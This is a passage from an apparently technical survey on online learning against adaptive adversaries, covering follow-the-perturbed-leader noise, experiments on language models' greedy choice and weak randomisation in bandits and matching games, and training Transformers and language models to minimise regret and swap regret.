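The adversary doesn't need to see p_t to play this sequence either. Hiding or randomising the learning rate doesn't help the learner much. Gravin and colleagues let the learner change its rate every round, or draw it from any distribution, and have the adversary begin the final stretch at a random time. With an even number of actions, the learner's regret in a long game is still at least two-thirds of √(T ln N / 2).

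### When FTPL draws its noise only once

Follow-the-perturbed-leader (FTPL) becomes predictable if it draws its noise only once, because its past actions reveal the threshold Z(2) − Z(1) at which it switches between two actions.

Suppose it draws both numbers from the range 0 to 50. An adversary that sees past actions, but not p_t, can defeat it by putting a loss of 10 on the action it expects next:

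- In round 1 it guesses action 1.
- After that it expects the learner to repeat its last action, until the learner switches for the first time.
- The switch locates the threshold between two neighbouring multiples of 10. The gap between the totals is always a multiple of 10, so the adversary can predict every later action.

The adversary guesses wrong at most twice. Over 25 rounds the learner loses at least 230 and the better action at most 120, so the regret is at least 110. Over T rounds the regret is at least 5T − 20. Wider noise would not help the learner, because a learner that takes longer to switch is easy to predict until it does.

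The usual proof for FTPL shows what goes wrong. Hartline compares the algorithm with an imaginary player that knows the current round's payoffs and plays whichever action has the highest total once they are included. Without noise, that player does at least as well as the best fixed action, because the leader's total never rises in a round by more than the player's payoff in that round. Noise makes it do slightly worse. FTPL has to choose without knowing the current payoffs, but the noise usually puts its leader so far ahead that one round cannot change which action leads, so both make the same choice.

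"Usually" here means on average over the noise, assuming that the losses do not depend on the noise. The adversary above chooses losses that do. After the switch, it keeps the gap within 10 of the threshold, so a single round can always change the leader. Hartline therefore states the guarantee for one initial draw only on inputs fixed in advance, and adds that a version that redraws every round has the same bound against adaptive inputs. *Oracle-Efficient Online Learning for Beyond Worst-Case Adversaries* (2022) describes the same failure for a learner that generates random data to guide its choices. If the learner reuses the data, the adversary can correlate later losses with them, and the data are no longer unbiased given the history.

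### Why fresh noise works

If FTPL draws new noise in every round, its past actions reveal only noise that it will never use again. Hutter and Poland turn this into a proof by working backwards from the last round. At any point, the noise already drawn affects only losses that the learner has already suffered. The most harmful continuation therefore depends on the past losses, not the past draws, so an adversary that reacts to the draws gains nothing over one that plans everything in advance. *Computing Equilibrium beyond Unilateral Deviation* (2026) uses the same idea to extend a guarantee for one-time noise against an oblivious adversary to fresh noise against an adaptive one.

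The argument needs full-information feedback because a bandit learner's future choices depend on its past actions. *Master Algorithms for Active Experts Problems based on Increasing Loss Values* notes this issue in its own proof, where the full algorithm depends on its past actions even though one part of it does not.

*Relax and Localize* (2012) notes that earlier analyses of FTPL assumed an oblivious adversary and needed an extra argument to cover adaptive ones. Its own proofs cover adaptive adversaries directly, for learners that draw fresh randomness in each round. *Prediction by Random-Walk Perturbation* (2013) studies an intermediate case in which the noise on each action follows a random walk, with each round adding a new random step to all the earlier ones. The paper assumes an oblivious adversary, and presumably has to, since an adversary that saw the learner's actions could infer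 much of the walk so far.

Fresh noise is also safer on a fixed sequence. On the alternating 25-round sequence that defeats FTL, with noise drawn uniformly from 0 to 50, the expected regret is about 25 for both one-time and fresh noise. With one-time noise, there is a 19% chance that the threshold falls between −5 and 5, in which case the learner behaves exactly like FTL and has a regret of at least 120. Otherwise it sticks to one action and has a regret of 5 or less. With fresh noise, the draws are independent, and the chance of losing in all of the last 24 rounds is about 4 in a million. Hutter and Poland note more generally that independent draws give much better bounds on the loss a learner actually suffers.

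### Noise that the reported probabilities reveal

Fresh noise protects the learner from an adversary that sees past actions. If the adversary also sees p_t, the protection depends on whether the learner draws the noise before or after reporting p_t.

Suppose FTPL draws fresh noise, finds the apparent leader, and reports a probability of 1 for that action. The adversary then sees the outcome of the draw before it sets the losses. Under the favourite-penalising rule, every margin is 0.5 and the regret over 25 rounds is at least 130, no better than FTL's. Reporting 0.95 instead of 1 lowers this bound only to 117.5.

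Suppose the same learner instead reports the probability, over all possible noise, that each action comes out as the leader, and draws the noise afterwards. With noise from 0 to 50, it reports 0.5 when the totals are level and 0.68 for the leader when the gap is 10. Its regret is 26.6. If both learners faced the same totals, they would play each action with the same probability as each other, and an observer who saw only their actions could not tell them apart. The adversary can distinguish them because it also sees p_t, which the earlier learner reports after drawing its noise.

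Averaging makes p_t depend only on past losses, as in Hedge, so bounds for fixed sequences still apply. Hutter and Poland add that if a learner can use the averaged probabilities as its decision, for example by splitting a stake between the actions, its bounds hold with certainty, not just in expectation.

A language model that samples a chain of reasoning and then reports near-certainty is like a learner that draws its action before the adversary chooses the losses. Averaging the model's probabilities over many runs would remove most of this exposure but take much more computation.

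For FTPL, the average is an integral that a computer can evaluate or, as Hutter and Poland suggest, estimate by repeated sampling. If the learner draws the noise 100 times, reports how often each action led, and then draws once more to act, its reported probabilities differ from 0.5 by about 0.04 on average when the totals are equal. The favourite-penalising rule exploits this sampling error, raising the regret over 25 rounds from 26.6 to about 32. With a fixed number of samples the error never shrinks, so the regret it causes grows linearly with T, by about 0.2 per round. To keep regret sublinear against an adversary that sees p_t, the learner would need to take more samples as the game gets longer.

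## Greedy choice and weak randomisation in later language models

Park and colleagues could not rule out linear regret for GPT-4 when they put each round's loss on the action to which it had given the higher probability. A model would do badly against such an adversary if it were greedy, putting nearly all the probability on the action with the best record so far, as follow-the-leader (FTL) does. It would also do badly if it failed to randomise, because its next move would be easy to guess. Experiments from 2025 and 2026 found both behaviours in other models, but in games where the models chose actions and no opponent saw their probabilities.

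### Greed in bandit tasks

In *LLMs are Greedy Agents*, Schmied, Bornschein and colleagues (2025) tested Google's open Gemma 2 models with 2, 9 and 27 billion parameters. The models played bandit games written out as text, each lasting 50 steps. At each step, the prompt listed a set of coloured buttons and the presses so far with their rewards, and the model chose the next button. Each button gave random rewards around a fixed average.

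With ten buttons, the smallest model tried four on average and the two larger ones tried 6.5. When the models answered without reasoning first, all three sizes tried 2.5. With 20 buttons, the largest models tried nine. The models stopped trying new buttons after about ten steps and settled on the best of those they had pressed, even though an untried button might have been better.

Schmied and colleagues also tested whether models copy frequent actions, using histories in which one action appeared up to 100 times. The smallest model, Gemma 2 2B, chose the repeated action 96% of the time, regardless of its reward. The 27B model did so only 14% of the time and tended to choose the action with the highest reward instead.

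The team then checked whether the 27B model lacked a good rule. They asked it to write out UCB, which adds a bonus to the average reward of rarely tried actions, then to compute each button's score and press the highest. The model identified the right button in 87% of its replies. In those replies, it pressed that button only 21% of the time and pressed the best of the buttons it had already tried 58% of the time (the paper's introduction gives 64%). Schmied and colleagues call this the "knowing-doing gap".

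Reinforcement learning on the game rewards reduced the problem but did not remove it. It lowered regret for the 2B and 9B models, and after 30,000 updates the share of the ten buttons that the 2B model tried had risen by about 12 percentage points. Adding a bonus for each new button during training raised the share tried from 50% to 70%. A simpler fix was the most effective: when the procedure tried every button once at the start, the 27B model did almost as well as UCB.

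### Why an adversary punishes greed for a different reason

In a bandit game, greed is costly because the learner never finds out what the other actions pay. Under full-information feedback this problem disappears.

An adversary that sees the learner's probabilities can exploit greedy choices because they are predictable. Follow-the-leader (FTL) uses the exact total loss of every action, yet it still loses 10 in every round under the favourite-penalising rule. Trying each action once at the start, which helped Gemma 2 27B, would not help FTL because it already has these totals.

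Schmied and colleagues treat UCB as the upper limit of performance in their games, but UCB is deterministic and therefore as predictable as greedy choice. A model could match UCB's score in every game and still do as badly as FTL against the favourite-penalising rule.

Schmied and colleagues recorded the models' button presses, not their stated probabilities. A model that always presses the same button might still give "60/40" if asked for its probabilities. The bandit results would matter more if the stated probabilities were as lopsided as the choices.

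The study included one game with an opponent, tic-tac-toe. Training raised the 2B model's average result against a random player from 0.15 to 0.75, where 1 is a win and 0 a draw. Against a strong search program, the average rose from −0.95 to 0. But tic-tac-toe does not test randomisation, because a player can be completely predictable and still never lose.

### Stating a mixture and sampling from it

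Matching pennies tests randomisation. One player wins if the two choices match and the other wins if they differ, so any player whose choice is easy to guess will lose. In the standard version, the only safe strategy is to choose each side at random with probability one half. A model can fail by choosing the wrong probabilities, or by choosing the right ones and then not sampling its choices from them.

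Yang and Zhang (2025), in *Failure to Mix*, tested separately whether models can randomise with a given probability. In 100 separate calls, they asked a model to answer "1" with that probability and "0" otherwise. When the requested probability was 45%, Gemini 2.5 Pro answered "1" 2% of the time. All eight models in the study switched from almost never answering "1" to almost always doing so as the requested probability passed 50%. Gemini did this even at the highest temperature setting, which should make its output more varied.

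In another of their tasks, the models had to work out the mixture themselves. A genetic sequence fitted genes A and B equally well, and earlier sequences suggested that A should get 40% of such cases. All five models that attempted the task derived the 40% figure but almost never answered A.

Misaki and Akiba (2025), in *String Seed of Thought*, show that testing a model with a fair coin can fail to reveal weak randomisation. They measured how far a model's answers strayed from the requested probabilities. Lower scores are better, and an ordinary random number generator scored about 2. OpenAI's o4-mini-high scored 3 when asked for heads half the time but 86 when asked for heads 30% of the time. GPT-4o scored 117 on the 30% task, the score for always answering tails, in each of ten batches of 100 calls.

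The newest of these experiments, Foster's *Do Language Models Mix?* (2026), tested Claude Haiku 5.5, GPT-6 Luna, Gemini 3.8 Flash and the open-weight models Gemma 4, Qwen3.8 and Nemotron 3.5 Lightning. When Foster asked for unequal probabilities, Haiku and Gemini always gave the more likely answer, and Luna gave the less likely one in 6 of 960 replies. Reasoning made some models worse at randomising. Nemotron gave the less likely answer 1,450 times out of 3,840 when it answered at once and 46 times when it reasoned first.

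Foster also had the models play single rounds of matching pennies for imaginary money. In some versions, the model, but not its opponent, got a larger prize for winning on one side. The model's safe strategy is still 50/50, because the opponent can exploit any other mixture. With the largest prize, all six models chose the side with the larger prize in at least 95% of replies when they reasoned first. Human subjects in an earlier experiment by Goeree and Holt chose it 96% of the time.

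With equal prizes, each model nearly always picked whichever action the prompt listed first. Haiku, Luna and Gemini each did so in 348 to 355 of 360 replies. The models' choices still came out close to 50/50 overall because Foster had reversed the order in half the prompts. An opponent who knew the prompt could have guessed almost every choice.

Foster read a random sample of replies from the games with unequal prizes. All 48 from Gemma 4, Qwen3.8 and Haiku (Haiku's as the player who wants to mismatch) contained the correct equilibrium mixture, followed by an argument for a single action. One Gemma 4 reply gave the reason as "But since I have to pick one".

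The distinction matters for GPT-4 because the favourite-penalising test scores the probabilities a model states. A model that stated (0.5, 0.5) and then always played action 1 would have the same expected loss as one that flipped a coin. The test therefore cannot detect most of the failures Foster and Yang and Zhang found.

### Patterns from one round to the next

When models can see their earlier choices, they tend to balance them too carefully. Foster asked each model to make ten 50/50 choices in a row and showed it its previous choices each time. Five of the six models switched actions in 80 to 99% of consecutive choices, while a fair coin would switch half the time. An opponent who always bet on a switch would have been right 80 to 99% of the time against those five models. All 48 of Gemma 4's sequences contained each action exactly five times, while coin flips would do that in about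 12 of 48.

Yang and Zhang saw similar corrections within a single reply. When they asked for two answers at once, the first followed the usual all-or-nothing pattern and the second compensated for it. The average moved closer to the requested probability, but the second answer was easy to predict from the first.

In repeated games, a language model's next move can depend on whether it just won or lost. Zheng, Zhou and Wang (2025), in *Beyond Nash Equilibrium*, had six models play 50-round games of rock-paper-scissors against each other and themselves. The models were GPT-4o, o1, Claude 3.5, Claude 3.7, DeepSeek-V3 and DeepSeek-R1. Together they played the three moves about equally often, although the payoffs in this version called for paper half the time. In 63 of 126 model runs, the next move depended measurably on whether the model had just won, lost or tied. The same was true of 36 of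 90 human players.

The clearest habit came after a loss, when GPT-4o and o1 switched in more than 70% of cases to the move that their last one would have beaten. For example, they would switch from rock to scissors, so an opponent who had just won with paper could exploit this by playing rock.

One of the two bots in the study happened to do that. After a win, it switched in the same direction 80% of the time, and after a loss it usually repeated its move. The bot followed this rule whatever its opponent did, so it was not an adaptive adversary. Still, a model that made the switch after 70% of its losses, and otherwise chose evenly between the other two moves, would lose 59% of the rounds that followed a loss, compared with a third if it chose at random.

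Five of the six models lost more rounds to this bot than they won. DeepSeek-R1 did worst, with about 20 more losses than wins per 50-round game, while Claude 3.7 won slightly more than it lost. People beat the bot by about six rounds on average. A player could also have beaten the bot by working out its rule, so the models lost partly because they didn't notice its pattern and partly because their own play had one.

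### Opponents that learn from past moves

Misaki and Akiba used opponents that did adapt. A language model played 100 games of rock-paper-scissors against each of ten bots that looked for patterns in both players' past moves. The model did not see the history. It lost consistently when the prompt let it choose freely, and did better but was still exploitable when told to choose at random.

Wang, Kasenberg and colleagues (2026), in *Discovering Differences in Strategic Behavior between Humans and LLMs*, found stronger play in longer games. Gemini 2.5 Pro, Gemini 2.5 Flash, GPT 5.1 and the open model GPT OSS 120B each played 20 games of 300 rounds against each of 15 bots. Some bots followed simple patterns, while others tracked the player's habits and countered its predicted next move.

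Against the two hardest adaptive bots, people and GPT OSS 120B won less often than random play would have, while the two Gemini models and GPT 5.1 won slightly more often. These three models also beat the human average against every adaptive bot. They had access to the history of the game, unlike the model in Misaki and Akiba's experiment.

This is the best evidence that newer models can avoid losing to an adapting opponent, but it does not show that they randomise. The adaptive bots were themselves predictable, so a model could avoid losing by guessing the bot's next move. Gemini 2.5 Flash's own moves were far from random. Wang and colleagues fitted a short program to its games across all the bots, and the program gave the model's actual moves a typical probability of 0.49, compared with 0.33 for random play. Some of this predictability was good play, since the best replies to a bot with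 a fixed pattern also follow a pattern.

In rock-paper-scissors, a player who works out a bot's rule can win most rounds. Working out the rule would help much less against the favourite-penalising adversary, which chooses the losses after seeing the model's probabilities. Even a model that knew the rule could not get its expected loss below 5 per round.

### Random numbers from a tool or a string

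Most of the sampling failures go away when a model has a source of randomness. In Misaki and Akiba's method, the model first writes a random string and then turns it into a choice, for example by adding up the character codes and taking the remainder after dividing by three. With this prompt, the model's average score against the ten adaptive bots was close to zero, about what you would expect from random play.

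Foster instead gave the models a tool that returned a random number between 0 and 1. All six then followed stated probabilities closely. In matching pennies, however, they had to decide for themselves whether to use the tool, and some usually didn't use it.

| Model | Average error on stated probabilities, without and with the tool (percentage points) | How often it used the tool in games with unequal prizes | Opponent's gain over equilibrium with the tool available |
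|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 5.5 | 16.8, 2.1 | nearly always | none detected |
| GPT-6 Luna | 18.7, 2.7 | 85% | none detected |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 15.5, 3.0 | 38% with the largest prize | between about 4% and 14% |
| Qwen3.8 | 18.4, 1.4 | 62% | between about 4% and 14% |
| Gemma 4 | 17.6, 0.9 | 7% | between about 4% and 14% |
| Nemotron 3.5 Lightning | 18.7, 1.0 | 94% | between about 4% and 14% |

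Foster estimated the opponent's gain by using half of each model's replies to find the opponent's best fixed choice and the other half to measure how much that choice would gain. This opponent learned once and then stopped. Foster leaves the study of opponents that keep adapting for future work.

Lingyu Yang's *Do LLMs Know When to Flip a Coin?* (2025) also separates the decision to randomise from the ability to do it, by offering models random choices that the system has already generated. Foster's results show why this is useful, since Gemma 4 was among the most accurate models when the prompt stated the probabilities but rarely used the tool when it had to choose its own strategy.

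Even with a tool or a random string to randomise its choice, a model would have to state its 50/50 mixture before drawing an action to be protected from the adversary. If it reported its probabilities after the draw, the report would reveal the action, as happens when follow-the-perturbed-leader (FTPL) draws its noise before reporting.

### How far this explains GPT-4's failure

Greedy choice is the most natural link to GPT-4's failure. If GPT-4 put most of its probability on the action with the lower total loss, its margins would have been large and its regret would have grown linearly. Schmied and colleagues show that smaller models choose this way when they look for the button with the highest reward, and that what a model writes can be much better than what it does. The favourite-penalising test scores only what the model writes.

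Poor sampling explains less, because GPT-4 did not need to sample well to get a low score. The tendency to reason towards a single answer might carry over. If a model settled on one action in its reasoning and then reported near-certainty in it, the adversary would exploit that. But in Foster's experiment, models often worked out the correct mixture and then abandoned it, so they might have reported the mixture if the prompt had asked for probabilities.

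Even a tiny constant preference for the first-listed action could also cause high regret, because every loss would fall on that action. However, Foster found that with reasoning, listing order mattered mainly when the payoffs gave a model no reason to prefer either action. Under the favourite-penalising rule, the two actions' total losses differ after the first round, so GPT-4 would have had to keep preferring action 1 while that action's losses grew.

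Telling these explanations apart requires looking at the probabilities GPT-4 stated in each round. Other models' button presses and coin flips can suggest what to look for, but they can't show which habit explains GPT-4's behaviour.

None of the experiments above repeats the favourite-penalising test on a reasoning model from 2025 or 2026, so GPT-4's result should not be assumed to hold for GPT 5.1, GPT-6 Luna or other recent models. Some evidence suggests they may differ. Wang and colleagues cite a 2024 study by Fan and colleagues in which GPT-4 did worse than people at reading an opponent in ten-round games of rock-paper-scissors, whereas GPT 5.1 did better than people in the 300-round version. Better play against bots does not show whether a model's stated probabilities would keep its regret sublinear. A direct test would need to record those probabilities over games of several lengths.

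## Transformers and language models trained to lower regret

Park and colleagues designed a training objective, called regret-loss, to lower a model's regret. They used it to train small Transformers, the type of neural network behind most language models. The trained networks had lower regret than GPT-4 under the favourite-penalising rule and on an alternating sequence with noise added, where GPT-4 had also failed, but they handled only numbers. Later work applied a related method to language models.

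### The largest regret as an objective

Supervised training needs examples of correct decisions, and in an adversarial game nobody knows the best action until the game is over. Regret-loss needs no such examples, because a trainer who generates the losses can compute the regret of whatever probabilities the network gives. In its ideal form, the objective is the network's regret on the worst possible sequence:

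L(θ) = max over ℓ_1, …, ℓ_T of Regret_θ(ℓ_1, …, ℓ_T)

Here θ stands for the network's parameters, and the maximum covers every sequence whose losses stay within a fixed range.

If the network computes p_t from past losses by a fixed function, this maximum also covers a strong adaptive adversary, since it includes any sequence that adversary produces. The small Transformers meet this condition because they output probabilities directly. A language model that samples its reasoning does not, so low average regret on every fixed sequence would not guarantee low regret against this adversary.

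Computing the maximum is too hard in practice, so Park and colleagues replace it with a weighted average over m randomly sampled sequences. If R_j is the regret on sequence j, the objective is the expected value of

Σ_j h(R_j) f(R_j, k) / Σ_j f(R_j, k)

The function h can be the square, for example, and f gives more weight to larger regrets, as R^k does. Suppose four sampled sequences have regrets of 2, 4, 6 and 8, and h leaves them unchanged. Their plain average is 5, and weighting by f = R^k raises it to 6 for k = 1, 6.7 for k = 2 and 7.9 for k = 10. As m and k both go to infinity, the objective approaches h of the true maximum regret.

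Park and colleagues also prove a guarantee for finite training data, in the limit of large m and k. If training on n groups of sequences finds the exact minimum, the network's worst-case regret, measured through h, is within about √(D/n) of the best its architecture allows, where D is the number of parameters. The guarantee therefore implies low regret only if the architecture can express a no-regret algorithm. The bound is also loose until n is well above D, which takes relatively little data for a small network but many billions of groups for a language model with billions of parameters.

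### Why a few random sequences miss the worst one

The experiments were far from this limit. When Park and colleagues varied the settings, they used m = 1, 2 and 4 and k = 1 and 2.

Follow-the-leader (FTL) shows how much such a small sample can miss. Suppose a coin flip in each round decides which of two actions has a loss of 10, and FTL splits its probability evenly when the two actions' total losses are equal. Its regret is then 5 times the number of rounds that start with equal totals. Over 25 rounds, its regret averages 20, but it reaches 65 if the totals are equal again after every second round, which happens in one sequence in 4,096. In a game of 100 rounds, the totals follow that pattern in about one sequence in 560 trillion.

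Average regret would be useless as a training objective here because every learner, including FTL and Hedge, has the same average regret against the coin flips.

Squaring the regret solves this problem. The average squared regret equals the square of the average regret plus the variance, and only the variance depends on the learner. Training therefore favours learners whose regret is about the same on every sequence. Cover's method has exactly the same regret on every sequence of this kind, so it minimises the objective even with m = 1.

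In principle, random sampling can thus produce the best worst-case learner, but only if the network is flexible enough and training finds the exact minimum. In practice, rare sequences have little influence. FTL's worst sequences contribute about 1 to its average squared regret of 549, so a network could do badly on them while barely raising the average.

### What a single attention layer learns

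Park and colleagues proved more about a very simple network, a single layer of linear self-attention. Such a layer adds up transformed versions of its inputs, each multiplied by a weight that depends on the input. Here the inputs are the past loss vectors:

output = Σ_i w(ℓ_i) (Vℓ_i + v)

The matrix V and the vector v are parameters, and the weight w(ℓ_i) is a linear function of ℓ_i plus a constant. The layer could therefore learn to give some loss vectors more weight than others.

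The theorem assumes one sampled sequence (m = 1), squared regret, and loss vectors drawn independently from a distribution symmetric around zero. The output is a point in a ball of radius R instead of a list of probabilities. Under these conditions, every global optimum gives each past loss vector the same weight, so the output is a fixed matrix times the sum of past loss vectors. If the losses of different actions are also uncorrelated, projecting the output onto the ball gives follow-the-regularized-leader (FTRL) with a quadratic penalty.

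A short calculation shows why this rule also works against an adversary. Let the output in round t be −cL_t, where L_t is the sum of the loss vectors before that round, and let L be the sum after the last round. Expanding ‖L‖² shows that the learner's total loss is (c/2)(Σ_t ‖ℓ_t‖² − ‖L‖²). The best fixed point in the ball lies directly opposite L and has a total loss of −R‖L‖. Therefore

Regret = R‖L‖ − (c/2)‖L‖² + (c/2) Σ_t ‖ℓ_t‖²

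The first two terms add up to at most R²/(2c) for any L. If c = R/√(Σ_t ‖ℓ_t‖²), the regret is at most R√(Σ_t ‖ℓ_t‖²), which grows like √T. This bound holds for every loss sequence, including one that an adversary chooses in response to the outputs. The calculation leaves out the projection, but FTRL with the projection has a bound of the same order.

Training on random losses therefore only has to find a suitable value of c. When the losses have unit variance, the optimal value is of order R/√(TN), the usual choice for FTRL. Most of the protection comes from the architecture, which is too limited to fit the training sequences in more complicated ways. A larger Transformer could learn a rule that works on the training losses but fails on others.

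Park and Ozdaglar (2026), in *Training with (Swap) Regret Loss in a Single-Layer Self-Attention Model*, point out another limitation. The projection is applied only after training, so the objective does not account for it. They study a network that outputs probabilities throughout, using softmax, which turns any list of numbers into positive numbers that sum to 1.

For this network, Park and colleagues had conjectured that Hedge is a stationary point of the regret-loss objective, where the gradient is zero. In ten training runs with 32 actions, the parameters moved towards Hedge. Park and Ozdaglar prove the conjecture for normally distributed losses, with a learning rate of order 1/√T up to logarithmic factors. But a stationary point need not be a minimum, so the proof does not show that training ends at Hedge.

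### Small Transformers against the adversary that defeated GPT-4

Park and colleagues trained single-layer networks and four-layer Transformers. On random losses, both had about as much regret as FTRL and GPT-4. When the losses rose or fell steadily and the training data had included such trends, both did better than FTRL and GPT-4. In repeated games with randomly generated payoffs, GPT-4 still had the lowest regret.

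The trained networks had about as much regret as FTRL, and less than GPT-4, in both cases where GPT-4 had failed: a noisy alternating sequence and the favourite-penalising rule.

The favourite-penalising test covers only one loss sequence per network, out of all those in the ideal objective. The rule always responds the same way to the same probabilities, and a trained network always responds the same way to the same losses, so every repetition produces the same game. The rule is also not the worst adversary for Hedge. The comparisons of different values of m and k used only random losses, so they do not show whether giving more weight to bad sequences helped against the adversary.

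In *Post-Training LLMs as Better Decision-Making Agents*, Park, Chen and colleagues (2025) repeated the adaptive test with a different training method and three actions. They trained a single attention layer on games of 25 rounds and tested it for 100 rounds. During training, its parameters came close to those of Hedge.

The paper reports a slope for each learner's regret curve and calls it a growth exponent. The value for follow-the-leader (FTL), 6.665, cannot be an exponent, because regret cannot grow faster than linearly in T. It is almost exactly FTL's regret per round when the adversary puts a loss of 10 on the learner's most likely action. FTL then loses 10 every round, while the best of the three actions loses 10 in only a third of the rounds.

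| Learner | Printed slope | Calculated regret per round |
|---|---|---|
| FTL | 6.665 | 6.667 |
| Network before training | 3.333 | 3.333, if it always gives equal probabilities |
| Network after training | 0.430 | – |
| FTRL, step size for 25 rounds | 0.332 | 0.333 |
| FTRL, step size for 100 rounds | 0.165 | 0.166 |

The author calculated the last column, using Hedge with a fixed step size for the FTRL rows. The close match suggests that the slopes are regret per round and that the trained network's regret was about 43 after 100 rounds, compared with about 667 for FTL. The network behaved like Hedge with a slightly larger step size than the one for 25 rounds.

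Park, Chen and colleagues describe the trained network's regret as sublinear on all the rewards they tested. If the network has become Hedge with a fixed step size, that cannot be right against this adversary, because its regret would grow linearly, reaching about 430 after 1,000 rounds. To stay a no-regret learner, the network would need a smaller step size for longer games, which would take either retraining or an architecture that can adjust the step size during play.

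### Fine-tuning language models on their best games

Regret-loss is hard to apply to language models because their decisions arrive as sampled text, and a trainer cannot easily trace the effect of a small parameter change through that sampling. Park, Chen and colleagues get around this with a procedure called Iterative Regret-Minimization Fine-Tuning:

1. The language model plays several complete games in each of many scenarios, with enough randomness for the games to differ.
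2. The trainer computes the regret of each game and keeps those with the lowest regret in each scenario.
3. The trainer fine-tunes the model to reproduce the text of those games, including its reasoning.
4. The improved model plays new games, and the process repeats.

The trainer needs the full losses to compute regret, but the model does not need them when it plays. The method also works with closed models whose owners offer fine-tuning, such as OpenAI's GPT-4o mini.

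Unlike regret-loss, which gives more weight to the sequences on which a model does worst, this procedure copies the games in which the model did best. A game can have low regret just because the model happened to favor the action that turned out well. With enough attempts per scenario, the model would favor the best action from the first round in the selected games, which no learner can do reliably.

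Imitating such games can still produce a good learner. The losses so far don't determine which action will win, so the model does best by giving each action the probability that it will finish best, given those losses. If the training losses are coin flips, this is nearly Cover's rule. Park, Chen and colleagues prove a related result for a single linear attention layer trained on normally distributed losses. When the number of attempts is infinite and the trainer keeps only the best one, projecting the layer's output onto a ball gives the output of FTRL with a quadratic penalty.

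However, the strategy a model learns depends on the losses it is trained on. If one action is better on average throughout each training game, the action that leads early usually finishes best, and the model learns to give it high probability. The model would then do badly against an adversary that penalises the leading action.

Choosing games by lowest regret is also the same as choosing them by lowest loss when all attempts in a scenario face the same losses, because the best fixed action then has the same total loss in every attempt. The two can differ when the losses react to the model. For instance, against the favourite-penalising rule, always answering (0.5, 0.5) gives the lowest possible loss but can give very high regret.

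### Results for language models

The team applied the method to three open models (Phi-3.5-mini, Gemma-2-9b and Qwen3-8B) and to GPT-4o mini. The full-information results for Gemma come from 50 games, each with 50 rounds and three actions, after training on 25-round games. The table gives the average regret across the 50 games, with the highest in brackets.

| Learner | Normally distributed rewards | Uniform rewards | Sine-wave rewards |
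|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma before training | 20.6 (137) | 28.5 (227) | 18.0 (187) |
| Gemma after training | 20.5 (93) | 12.1 (122) | 13.3 (140) |
| FTRL | 28.0 (50) | 38.9 (55) | 12.3 (54) |

Training lowered both Gemma's average regret and its highest regret in all three settings, although the average barely changed with normally distributed rewards. With normally distributed and uniform rewards, its average was lower than FTRL's. But its highest regret was still about two to two and a half times FTRL's, and an adversary would look for the games where regret is highest. Training also lowered Gemma's regret on alternating, noisy alternating and yes-or-no rewards, none of which were used in training.

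In bandit games with a new type of reward, the highest regret fell after training from 195 to 172 for Gemma and from 228 to 187 for Qwen3-8B. The regret of UCB, a standard algorithm, was at most 41 and 55 in the same settings. For both models, the distribution of final regret did not differ significantly before and after training (p = 0.28).

The open models may be exposed to an adversary because of how they produced their probabilities. Some had trouble writing valid lists of probabilities, so the team asked for an action and used the probabilities that the model gave to each action's name when it wrote its answer, after its reasoning. In one published example, Qwen3-8B writes in its reasoning that it will continue with action 2, then immediately gives its answer. The probability of action 2 at that point is presumably close to 1, even if the model would have reached another action by reasoning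 again.

Training may even make a model's stated probabilities more lopsided. In another example, GPT-4o mini was choosing between three kinds of advertising, and print had performed well in earlier rounds. In round 95, the untrained model lowered the probability of print from 0.89 to 0.84 to explore the others, while the trained model raised it from 0.89 to 0.94. Raising it was sensible in that game, where one option was reliably better. But against an adversary that put a loss of 10 on the favourite, the trained model would have had an expected loss of 9.4, compared with 8.4 for the untrained model. This is a single example, and measuring the effect would require running the favourite-penalising test before and after training.

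### Training against swap regret

Park and Ozdaglar extend regret-loss to swap regret, which compares the learner with the best rule for replacing each action with another. Suppose a learner plays action 1 in two rounds with losses (1, 0) and action 2 in two rounds with losses (0, 1). Its total loss is 4, and either fixed action would have lost 2, so its ordinary regret is 2. Swapping the two actions would have reduced its loss to 0, so its swap regret is 4.

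Low swap regret limits how far an opponent can exploit the learner. If every player achieves it, it also leads to a correlated equilibrium, in which no player can gain by replacing one recommended action with another. Ordinary no-regret learning ensures only that no player gains by switching to one fixed action throughout.

Hedge can have low ordinary regret but noticeably higher swap regret. In the 25-round game against the favourite-penalising rule, Hedge's ordinary regret was 19, the loss it would have avoided by replacing action 1 with action 2. Replacing action 2 with action 1 at the same time would have saved another 9, so its swap regret was about 28.

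Blum and Mansour's classical method for keeping swap regret low runs a separate no-regret algorithm for each action. The algorithm for action i recommends probabilities for playing each action in place of i. The learner chooses a mixed strategy that stays the same when every action's probability is redistributed according to these recommendations. Each algorithm then receives the round's losses multiplied by p_t(i), the probability that the learner played its action. Any gain from replacing actions would therefore appear as regret in these algorithms, which keep their regret low.

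Park and Ozdaglar build this structure into a network with several attention units, called heads, working in parallel. They prove that the swap-regret objective has a stationary point at which each head runs Hedge and the whole network carries out the Blum–Mansour method. As with their result for ordinary regret, this shows that training could come to rest at this algorithm, but not that it will reach it from a random start.

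### Leaving the choice to an outside algorithm

A designer can also leave the language model unchanged and have another algorithm choose its strategy. Suppose the designer writes five strategies as instructions, such as "repeat what worked last time" or "vary your choices". In each round, a bandit algorithm such as EXP3 draws one, the language model follows it, and the algorithm uses the resulting loss to update its probabilities. ALSO, a method from May 2026, uses an adversarial-bandit algorithm to choose the strategy and is presented without a formal guarantee.

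Delegation needs no retraining and uses a well-understood algorithm, but bandit feedback makes learning slower. With five strategies, 100 rounds and losses between 0 and 1, the usual regret bound for EXP3 is about 40. Hedge would have a bound of about 9 if it received the losses of all five strategies after each round.

Even if EXP3's bound applies, it covers only regret against the five listed strategies. If all five lead the model to make predictable choices, the system can have low regret against them but high regret against the underlying actions. A strategy is also less stable than an action, since how the model follows an instruction may depend on the game's entire history.

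If the language model outputs its probabilities after receiving the instruction, they may reveal to the adversary which strategy EXP3 has drawn. To avoid this, the system would have to show the adversary the average of the model's probabilities over all five strategies, which requires running the model at least five times per round.

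## Learners with too little memory

Hedge keeps a running total of each action's losses. With a million actions, a million rounds and losses of 0 or 1, each total takes 20 bits, so all the totals together take 20 million bits. When a learner can't store that much, the regret it can achieve depends heavily on what the adversary sees. The table shows how much memory a learner needs to keep its regret to a small share of T, ignoring constants and logarithmic factors.

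| Adversary | Memory needed | With a million actions |
|---|---|---|
| Oblivious | a power of log(NT) | very little |
| Adaptive (sees past actions) | √N | 1,000 |
| Strong adaptive (also sees p_t) | N | 1,000,000 |

### When the losses are fixed in advance

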